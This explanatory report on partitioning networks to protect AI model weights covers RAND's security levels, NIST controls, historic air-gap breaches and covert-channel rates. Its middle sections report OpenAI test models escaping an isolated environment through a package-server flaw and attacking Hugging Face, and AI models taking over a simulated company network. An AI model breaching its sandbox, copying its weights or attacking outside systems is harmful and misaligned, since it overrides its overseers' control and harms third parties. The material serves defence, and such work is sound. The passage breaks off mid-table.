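# Separating AI model weights from the rest of a secure network

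## What is being protected, from whom, and what partitioning means

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Producing a reply is called inference. To do this, a company loads the weights onto AI chips with a fairly short program that specifies how to combine them with the user's text. Anyone else who has the weights, the program and enough chips can do the same.

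A company that keeps its weights secret has to guard a file that its own staff and customers use all day. One way to do this is partitioning, which means splitting the network into separate parts, putting the machines that hold the weights in one of them, and controlling what passes in and out. Separation costs money and slows researchers down, so the right amount depends largely on whether the likely attacker is, for example, an amateur or a foreign intelligence service.

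### What a thief gains

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report focuses on weights rather than training data or source code, partly because weights take so much to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights also reflect the training data and the engineers' algorithmic improvements. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and work, but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker may be able to infer it from them.

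People can also misuse a model without stealing it, by sending it harmful requests through the owner's website or programming interface. The owner can limit this misuse by training the model to refuse, logging what users ask, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. The owner has no such control over a stolen copy, because the thief runs it on other machines and nobody can call it back. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group on the defence of AI data centres, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the owner added before release. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

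All this concerns models whose owners keep the weights closed. Once a company publishes a model's weights, guarding particular copies has no point.

### Why size helps

The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day, take up a terabyte or more. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data or read it out over the phone, and it is harder to smuggle out over a network than a document is. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" for this reason, though IAPS also warns that a thief can easily use them.

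In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's work from weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. They found that some of the most valuable ideas lack the "size defense" that weights have. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Thiergart makes the same point about secrets that amount to a couple of lines of code. Ideas are also scattered across chat messages, slides, source code and people's heads, while a company can keep its weights in a few known places.

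A stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, though it may remain useful for several generations of models. Stolen weights can be used immediately. They may also reveal some of the ideas that went into them, so a company that wants to protect its ideas has to protect its weights too.

The size of the weights offers only limited protection, though. Two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a matchbox, and a data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second moves them in under three minutes. Weights are too large to memorise, pass on in conversation or leak through a slow hidden channel. But size mainly gives the defender a large file or transfer to look for when the thief is an employee with a drive in a pocket or an intruder on a fast connection.

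The other advantage is that hardly anyone needs to read the file. A researcher who wants to question the model or train it further only needs a server to run the computation with the weights and return the results. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. From its second level of security upwards, it also recommends keeping weights only on servers, not on laptops. In May 2025, however, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

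The disadvantage is that the weights have to be in use. A company could lock a backup copy in a vault, but not the copies it uses to serve customers. RAND names constant online availability as the main obstacle to isolating a commercial model. It distinguishes five settings in which a company may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation on another organisation's premises. Each setting has its own users and connections.

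### RAND's scales of attack and defence

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a flaw in old software
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
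- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for example by finding a second, less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its replies
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and the reading of signals that hardware gives off
- physical access, from an evaded door lock to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks, through equipment, code or vendors
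- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates

Partitioning helps most against the first two categories, where an attacker typically breaks into an ordinary machine and has to work towards the weights from there. It does little to stop a bribed employee who works inside the protected part, and nothing to stop someone who copies a model's behaviour by collecting its public replies. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

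Two scales build on this list. Operational Capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Security Level (SL1 to SL5) grades defences by the attacker they can hold off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used both scales unchanged in their work on protecting ideas.

| | Attacker | Scale of one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
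| 2 | OC2: professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack infrastructure | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources and good access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
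| 4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure decades in the making | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The steps between attacker levels are uneven, and from OC4 to OC5 the number of people grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. RAND describes the defences at SL1 to SL4 as likely to work, but says only that SL5 could plausibly be claimed to work. In 2024 it judged SL5 unachievable for the time being.

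To connect the two scales, RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each type of attacker was to succeed at each attack against an average technology company with basic security. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the corresponding attack. Attackers' chances can differ widely. For example, RAND (2024) wrote in its announcement of the study that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the strongest state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that worries only about criminals and disgruntled staff can ignore those eight, which is a large part of why the upper levels cost so much more.

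These scores are averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but hardly agreed at all about the highest levels, where the stakes are greatest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also suspects that its scores are too low for state attackers, since most of their operations never become public. The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary but much less reliable for predicting whether a given network will withstand an attack.

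*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements. It adopts the OC5 attacker at full scale, meaning about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research, whose models a rival state would badly want. The first priority is to protect the "covered model", which its owner has judged capable enough to need this treatment, by placing it in an isolated subnetwork called the Weight Enclave. The draft also counts AI models among the possible insiders, since a model that pursues its own goals might try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out. RAND's 2024 scale has no separate class for this threat. The draft does not yet contain measures aimed specifically at it,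 because they would overlap heavily with the defences against states.

In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier companies were between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with some well below that range and a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies do not publish their security levels.

### What partitioning means

The standard definitions come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers call it SP 800-53 and refer to its measures by short codes. The SL5 Standard consists of additions to the catalogue.

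SC-32, system partitioning, calls for dividing a system into components in separate physical or logical domains, with managed interfaces that restrict or prohibit traffic among them. A managed interface is a gateway, firewall, guard or similar device between two domains. Under SC-7, boundary protection, an organisation must monitor and control what passes through these interfaces, both at the system's outer edge and at key points inside. One extension, SC-7(21), uses the same devices to isolate the components that serve a particular function, which for an AI company could be the servers that store and run the weights. Another, SC-7(5), requires the interfaces to block all traffic by default and allow only approved connections.

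The third entry, AC-4, covers information flow, which separates partitioning from ordinary access control. Access control determines who may see information, while flow control determines where it may travel, whoever is asking. For example, an engineer may have every right to work with a weights file that has no permitted route to the engineer's laptop. With access control alone, a thief who steals the engineer's password can use the engineer's rights from anywhere, whereas flow control still blocks transfers to places without a permitted route.

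NIST leaves blanks in these entries where each organisation specifies which components to separate, on what grounds, and whether to separate them physically or logically. Two companies can therefore both report that they partition their systems even if one has put its weights in a locked building and the other has changed settings on a network switch.

Physical separation means different equipment in different places, protected by locks, guards and careful cabling. NIST lists three degrees: separate racks in one room, separate rooms, and separate sites. The cabling is easy to get wrong because, as NIST notes, systems of different sensitivity often share equipment rooms, wiring closets and cable routes, where one wrongly plugged cable can connect them. Distance is not enough if a cable runs between two buildings, because the separation between their networks is then only as good as the device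 at the end of the cable.

Logical separation divides equipment that the domains share. An organisation can put the domains on different subnetworks (groups of addresses with a router or firewall between them), run them in different virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical machine), or encrypt each domain's traffic with a different key. This is far cheaper than using separate equipment, and an administrator can rearrange it in an afternoon. It works only if the software has no exploitable flaws, the settings are correct and the keys stay secret. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, guidance from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, accepts any technical means of keeping public-facing machines logically apart from internal ones, so long as nothing crosses without inspection and authorisation. Domains that share hardware may also leak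 information in ways a firewall can't detect. A program in one domain can send a signal by varying how busy it keeps a shared processor, and a program in another can read the signal by timing its own work. NIST acknowledges that such covert channels usually can't be eliminated completely without a heavy loss of speed.

Anyone who can change the settings of a logical boundary can remove it. If the firewall's control panel is reachable from the office network, a thief with an administrator's password can rewrite the firewall's rules instead of breaking through it. NIST's SC-32(1) addresses this by moving privileged functions, such as changing those rules, into a separate physical domain.

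### One stolen laptop, two networks

Taking control of an engineer's laptop is the easy part of an attack on an AI company. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

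Take first a flat network, where every machine can open a connection to every other.

1. The attacker searches the laptop and finds saved passwords, login tokens and perhaps notes on where things are. If the laptop holds a copy of the weights, the attack is nearly over.
2. From the laptop the attacker scans the network. Everything replies: colleagues' computers, test machines, backup servers, the servers with the weights.
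3. The attacker tries the engineer's passwords on the weights server. If the engineer lacks the rights, the attacker looks for a neglected machine with an old flaw, breaks into it, and waits for an administrator to log in there and leave better credentials behind.
4. With those credentials the attacker opens the weights server and reads the file. The server checks the password, and the password is valid.
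5. The attacker sends the file to a machine on the internet. Over a connection of one gigabit per second two terabytes take about four and a half hours, one night's work, and the traffic may look like a backup.

Passwords were the only real barrier, and every machine in the company was a place to look for one.

The company now partitions its network into an office domain for laptops and email, a research domain for code and experiments, and a third domain for the servers that store and run the weights. Firewalls between the domains block all traffic by default. Staff who work with the weights connect through one gateway, where the company can check and record each session. This fits NIST's SC-7(15), which covers dedicated, managed interfaces for privileged accounts.

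The attacker compromises the laptop exactly as before and finds the same passwords on it, but no weights. This time, the network scan shows other office machines and the gateway, but the weights server does not reply. If the attacker finds an administrator's password, it works only at the gateway, where the company can require a hardware key and, for sensitive actions, a second person's approval. The attacker can still wait until the engineer logs in and then use the open session. That lets the attacker do whatever the engineer can do, which in a well-built system means running approved jobs and querying the model. If the gateway has no command for copying the weights file, the attacker can't copy it through the stolen session.

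To get the file, the attacker has to compromise the gateway or slip hostile code into a job the engineer submits. Even then, the weights server has no route to the internet, so two terabytes would have to come back through the gateway and the office network, past whatever monitoring the company has there. If someone notices the laptop behaving oddly, the company can cut it off from everything else, a capability that NIST lists as SC-7(20).

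How much this partitioning helps depends on the attacker. A lone OC2 hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 will most likely choose another target. An OC3 gang has months to study the gateway and may find a mistake in its settings, and an OC3 insider may already have an account on the far side. An OC4 team may well know of an unpublished flaw in the gateway's software, since RAND expects capable attackers to have several such flaws at any time. For SL4 and above, RAND therefore recommends building the critical restrictions at crossings like this one into hardware rather than relying on software alone.

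## Isolated networks that were crossed

The strictest way to partition a network is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside. An intruder on the internet then has no gateway to probe and no login page on which to try a stolen password. Armies, embassies and industrial plants have used air gaps for decades, and attackers have crossed quite a few of them. In most publicly known cases, a person carried the attack across on a storage device, usually without knowing it.

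### Attacks that travelled on USB drives

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case. The program, roughly half a megabyte in size, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. It arrived on USB drives, probably through contractors who worked at the plant. It altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that it may have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has confirmed this.

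The air gap made the Stuxnet attack harder. The attackers could not control the program from outside, so they had to learn in advance how the plant's equipment was set up and build in everything the program would need. But their goal was to break machinery, so they only had to get data in. Someone who wanted to corrupt a model's weights would be in much the same position, while someone who wanted to steal them would also have to get out a file about four million times the size of Stuxnet.

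The infection of US military networks in 2008 looks more like an attempt at theft. The military keeps its classified networks apart from its unclassified ones. Daniel (2010) reported in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* that an infected flash drive in a Defense Department computer led to what the department then considered the worst breach ever of its computers. In remarks carried by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS), William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, later said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he added, the department had not thought that anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

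The malicious program, known as agent.btz, spread on both the classified and unclassified networks. Lynn called it a "digital beachhead" from which data could be sent to servers under foreign control, but he gave no figure for how much data actually left. A file on the classified network would presumably have needed a second trip on a drive to get out. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* adds that the clean-up took nearly 14 months and that some people close to the case doubted a foreign spy agency was responsible. The Pentagon banned USB drives and switched off the Windows feature that runs programs automatically when someone plugs a drive in.

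Whoever used that thumb drive seems to have been moving data for ordinary reasons. An isolated network still needs files from outside, and without a cable, people will carry them in. This is a bigger problem for an AI company than for most owners of isolated networks, because its researchers constantly need new code, software packages and training data on the network that holds the weights.

A more recent group of attackers designed its tools to carry stolen files back out of isolated networks. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* describes a 2019 attack on the air-gapped computers of a South Asian embassy in Belarus. The security company ESET attributed it to GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. The group later targeted a government organisation in the European Union with a new set of tools. According to ESET's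 *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), the attackers gave infected computers different jobs. Some collected and sorted files of interest, some passed commands and settings to other machines, and some sent the stolen files out. USB drives carried commands to the isolated computers and brought documents back to the connected ones.

ESET reconstructed the theft from the tools it found, which show more about how the group organised it than about how much was taken. No total is public. The targets were confidential documents, which are small, so a spy can wait for someone to carry a few megabytes out on a drive the next time they walk between two rooms. Moving two terabytes this way would take thousands of trips with small drives, or one trip with a large, mostly empty drive that nobody checked.

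### What ESET's 17 examples have in common

ESET also surveyed all the malware of this kind that it could find. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a set of slides by two of the company's researchers, defines it as a program, or a set of programs working together, that gives the attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate with an air-gapped system. The slides divide this malware into connected and offline frameworks. In a connected framework, the attacker also controls an internet-connected computer at the victim's organisation, and drives carry data between it and the isolated machines. An offline framework has no such relay, so someone on site has to bring the drive in and, if the aim is theft, collect it again.

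The survey covered 15 years and found 17 frameworks. SecurityWeek reported that all 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers. Four surfaced in 2020. ESET attributed some to states with high confidence, while the attribution of others is disputed.

All 17 attackers used a physical drive, despite a large academic literature on more exotic methods. This suggests that an organisation that strictly controls removable media closes the route that attackers have used. The survey is weaker evidence about which operating systems attackers target, because a company that sells protection for Windows computers will mostly find Windows malware, and the list omits undiscovered frameworks. The servers that train and run large AI models mostly use Linux, so the survey is a poor guide to how often anyone has tried to attack similar machines this way.

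An air gap also helps attackers by blocking automatic updates, so old flaws stay open unless someone brings the fixes in by hand, probably on a USB drive. Dorais-Joncas, quoted by ESET, warned that air gaps do not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits.

### An insider with a disc

In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied files from the military's isolated classified network onto rewritable CDs and carried them out of a guarded room. The files included about 250,000 diplomatic cables and nearly half a million field reports, which Manning gave to the publisher WikiLeaks. Manning did not need malware, because Manning's genuine user account had access to the files. The Pentagon had restricted USB drives, but the computers still had disc writers because staff used discs for their work.

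*The Guardian*, one of the newspapers that published the cables, put their size at 1.6 gigabytes. A two-terabyte set of weights is more than 1,000 times larger and would have filled nearly 2,900 CDs. That size might have offered some protection in 2010, but a good portable drive now writes about a gigabyte per second, so copying the weights takes a little over half an hour.

An air gap does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive and carrying it out. The employee needs permission to read the weights as a file, a port that accepts the drive, and a way to get it out of the building. A company can remove each of these, for instance by letting staff run the model without giving them the file, by blocking ports, or by searching people as they leave. The SL5 Standard has rules for physical media around its Weight Enclave for the same reason. If a company has isolated its network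 but still lets people plug in drives, an employee with a drive is probably the most serious remaining threat.

### Radio, sound and light

Even if a company controls its drives and searches its staff, malware on an isolated computer can still send data out by making the hardware give off a signal, though a receiver must be close enough to pick it up. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of research on these attacks, describes two stages. The attacker first has to get malware in, through the supply chain, contaminated software or an insider. The malware then gathers data and transmits it through a physical covert channel, which only helps with this second stage.

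Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published many of them. The group's programs have made memory chips and video cables emit faint radio signals, blinked a hard drive's activity light too fast to see, and varied the speed of a cooling fan so that a nearby microphone could detect the changes. Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz, at the Fraunhofer research institute FKIE in Germany, sent near-ultrasonic messages between laptops up to about 20 metres apart, using only built-in loudspeakers and microphones. The table gives the published rates and the time each channel would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and a terabyte of weights.

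| Channel | Source | Published rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical: hard drive light | Guri's group, 2017 | 4,000 bits per second | under 0.1 seconds | 63 years |
| Electromagnetic: memory chips | Guri's group, 2024 | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| Electromagnetic: video cable | Guri's group, 2014 | 480 bits per second | 0.5 seconds | 530 years |
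| Acoustic: laptop loudspeaker | Hanspach and Goetz, 2013 | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Acoustic: cooling fan | Guri's group, 2016 | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |

For the second row, a terabyte is 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits, which takes 8 × 10^9 seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the transfer takes roughly 250 years, and a two-terabyte model takes roughly 500.

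These are top rates from laboratories, mostly with the receiver a few metres away, and they would probably be lower in a noisy server hall. Even over a channel 100 times faster than the memory chips, a terabyte would take two and a half years. An attacker might do better by infecting many machines and having each send a share of the file. A thousand servers sending 1,000 bits per second each would need about three months per terabyte. That is less far-fetched, at least on paper, but someone would have to hide a receiver in the building that could separate a thousand overlapping signals, and keep it running the whole time.

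An encryption key, unlike the weights, is short enough that even a cooling fan can transmit it in minutes, so someone with a receiver needs only one short visit. Companies encrypt their weights, and a thief who has already taken an encrypted copy from an ordinary backup server needs only the 256-bit key to get the whole model. A company that relies on size to protect its weights therefore has to guard the keys at least as carefully, and should avoid leaving encrypted copies anywhere it would not trust with plain ones. Shielding against emanations, which the SL5 Standard also covers, mainly protects keys, passwords and other short secrets. For the weights themselves, the same arithmetic is the basis for limiting how much data can leave a network in a given time.

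### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

Crossing a well-built boundary used to require skilled people and a lot of their time. In 2026, AI models started doing this work on their own.

That July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with reduced safeguards to find the limit of their abilities, in what OpenAI (2026) called a highly isolated environment. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach one internal server that fetched software packages from outside for them. In NIST's terms, this server was a managed interface. The models found a flaw in its software that the vendor did not know about and used it to reach the open internet.

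The agents, which are copies of a model working by themselves, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material about the test they were taking. Avcioglu (2026) describes the extent of the damage in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, based on OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

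OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on the package server in early July did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the server, tightened its access controls and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

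Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alarm in OpenAI's monitoring went off on 19 July, and on 20 July the company worked out that its own models were the intruders. Forlini also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through the package server. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep most of the agents apart, so the separation between them had failed as well.

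This case is imperfect evidence about the protection of weights. OpenAI built the environment to run tests, with a third-party product at its one crossing point, and an enclosure built for weights should be stronger. The attackers also started on the inside. The case is still relevant because the design was the usual one for a partitioned network, with everything blocked except a single approved path. Models also normally start on the inside, because the company has to run them somewhere. Thiergart and colleagues had already listed AI models among the possible insiders in their draft of the SL5 Standard. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the worst case, in which an escaped model copies its own weights to a server that the company does not control.

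OpenAI shut down the internal prototype that had led the attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also announced more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control over who and what can reach model weights. It accepted that the stricter settings would slow research while the flaws were being fixed.

### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the same kind of ability under more controlled conditions. On 1 December 2026, it published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault (Mathur, *OpenAI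 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July escape, never succeeded.

Zero Energy is a partitioned network that imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate Windows domains for the office, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a way in, and the models had to gain administrator control of the research domain without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

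As recently as April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Several of the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was monitoring the network, and nobody would have responded to an alarm. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although without passwords, so the outer boundary was not properly tested. The models defeated the separation inside the network, which is supposed to hold after an attacker has taken over someone's laptop. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models starting both outside and inside it.

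Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, concluded that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports. He did think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. AISI regards its own figures as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models behaved in ways that suggested further ability, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

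The lack of defenders is the most important of these caveats, but it is only partly reassuring, because monitoring can take days to catch an agent. OpenAI had monitoring in July, and its agents were still active for eleven days after the package server was rebuilt before an alarm led anyone to them, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day.

The price weakens the assumption behind RAND's attacker levels that budget, headcount and skill rise together. An OC2 attacker, a lone professional with a $10,000 budget, could pay for nearly 60 runs at $168 each. With such a model, that attacker could do work that previously needed a team, at least once inside a network. For now, the safeguards on commercial models hinder this. But Haigh expects models with comparable abilities and openly published weights during 2027, and anyone can remove the safeguards from those.

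OpenAI's test environment and Zero Energy were both connected networks, with software controlling what could cross between their parts. AI makes flaws in such software much easier to find. Without a cable between two networks, however, an attacker on the internet still needs somebody to carry a drive between them, even with AI's help. This is a reason to prefer physical separation where a company can manage it. But a company that serves its model to customers has to keep at least one connection open, and it should assume that someone will eventually find a flaw in whatever guards that connection.

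## Level 3: segmentation inside a connected company network

An AI company's customers send requests around the clock and its staff log in from several offices, so the machines that hold the weights have some path to the internet, even if it runs through other machines. Security Level 3 (SL3) is the highest of RAND's security levels that does not require physical separation.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns this level into a standard. It consists of 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and covers 31 attack vectors that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use. That is close to the 30 implied by RAND's 2024 ratings, which put eight of 38 attacks out of such attackers' reach. RAND designed the controls for a company to introduce gradually over six to twelve months. In 2024, RAND presented its levels as guidelines and warned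 against treating them as requirements, so the new standard is a step towards something an auditor could check.

The 2024 report already contained a detailed SL3 benchmark, which focuses mainly on giving attackers less to attack. The report quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that any exposed software will eventually turn out to have a bug.

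### Where the weights may be stored

Firewalls around the weights are of little use if there is another copy outside them. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to another internal server, as long as the company prevents or looks for copies that break its rules. At SL3, RAND wants the weights kept in a small number of centrally managed places. Training, research and customer service may each have a copy, but employees can't make more on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any new full copy, for instance one for a new data centre.

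Machines that store the weights or encryption keys must not run less secure applications. The company also can't share these machines with a cloud provider's other customers, although such sharing is normal in cloud computing. If the weights are in the cloud, they need a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud.

The benchmark also requires every route from a public area to the servers to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards must look for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and search for unauthorised devices about once a month.

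RAND also publishes shorter lists of controls online. Its table for model weights includes segmenting the systems that process them and isolating their storage from outside access. *Baseline Security Controls* adds firewalls and intrusion detection for training in the cloud, 90 days of camera footage and entry records, and tracking of discarded hardware until it is destroyed. Each control is described in a single line, and most set no threshold. A company could claim to "isolate weight storage" with only one firewall rule, so the 2024 benchmark is a better guide to how much isolation SL3 requires.

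### Using the weights without reading the file

At SL3, nobody should be able to open the weights as an ordinary file, not even the people who work with them every day. RAND suggests several alternative kinds of access.

Customers need only the simplest kind of access, sending text and receiving the model's output. Researchers who train the model further can use two functions that run on the server. One takes the numerical form of a text and returns the results of the model's last layer. The other takes a correction to those results and calculates backwards to find the corresponding correction to the input. The weights stay on the server in both cases.

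Designing such functions takes more than leaving out a "copy" command. If a function returns one weight at a time, a short program can copy the weights by calling it a trillion times. RAND also warns about letting engineers choose their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, because a suitable formula can produce a score that reveals the weights. The security team therefore has to examine each function for ways to extract the weights a little at a time.

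For researchers who need to run code that nobody has reviewed, RAND proposes a server that accepts any code but releases very little data, for example less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes per hour adds up to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or under 0.2 per cent of a two-terabyte model.

RAND's other example is much looser, suggesting a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could extract 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of the same model. A thief may not need the whole file, because models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, which shrinks a model with a trillion weights to 500 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need over 40 years to extract that much, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. The quota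 therefore protects better against a lone insider than against someone who has taken over the account system. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

The most flexible option is a small air-gapped room inside the company. Engineers can do whatever they like with the weights there, because the computers have no network connection or working ports and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This option costs more and is hard to provide for many people.

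These restrictions are inconvenient for research. Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) require full access to the weights and don't work with any of these options. A company would have to rewrite the tools or send their users to the isolated room. This probably explains some of the resistance to SL3, since it most slows down the people trying to improve or understand the model.

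### Who has access, and who checks

The benchmark sets limits on the number of people with each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the server with limited output
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 may make copies

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces make the dispute less important, because a researcher who can only query the model is much less of a risk than one who can read the weight file.

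No outside service may have access, and employees must renew their permissions periodically. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no emergency command may skip the second approval. This protects against stolen accounts and dishonest employees.

The benchmark combines these limits with "zero trust", which means that a system checks every user, device and request, even when the request comes from inside the company network. Segmentation is still a useful backup because a software flaw may cause an access check to fail.

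Logging also becomes stricter with each level. At SL1, the company records which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it keeps records that nobody can edit. At SL3, staff regularly read a sample of these records, and software checks for sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. The company also compares the software around the weights with a protected reference copy to detect tampering.

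Records help only if somebody understands them, and OpenAI's staff missed the early signs of their agents' escape. RAND therefore wants outside experts to attack the system regularly, using real employee passwords and full knowledge of its design. It also suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm if anyone opens the copy, though many experts think such traps don't work.

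SL3 requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. If testers break through either layer, RAND considers the whole system to have failed.

### How isolation tightens from SL1 to SL5

Each level in the 2024 report includes all the measures of the levels below it. The percentages in the table are examples, and RAND says that setting the SL4 limit accurately will take more research.

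| Level | Where the weights may be | How people and programs reach them | Limit on data going out | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, but other places are allowed | Relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs it | None | Not specified |
| SL2 | Only on servers, though there may be many internal copies | From the internal network or an encrypted connection to it, with a hardware key | None | Not specified |
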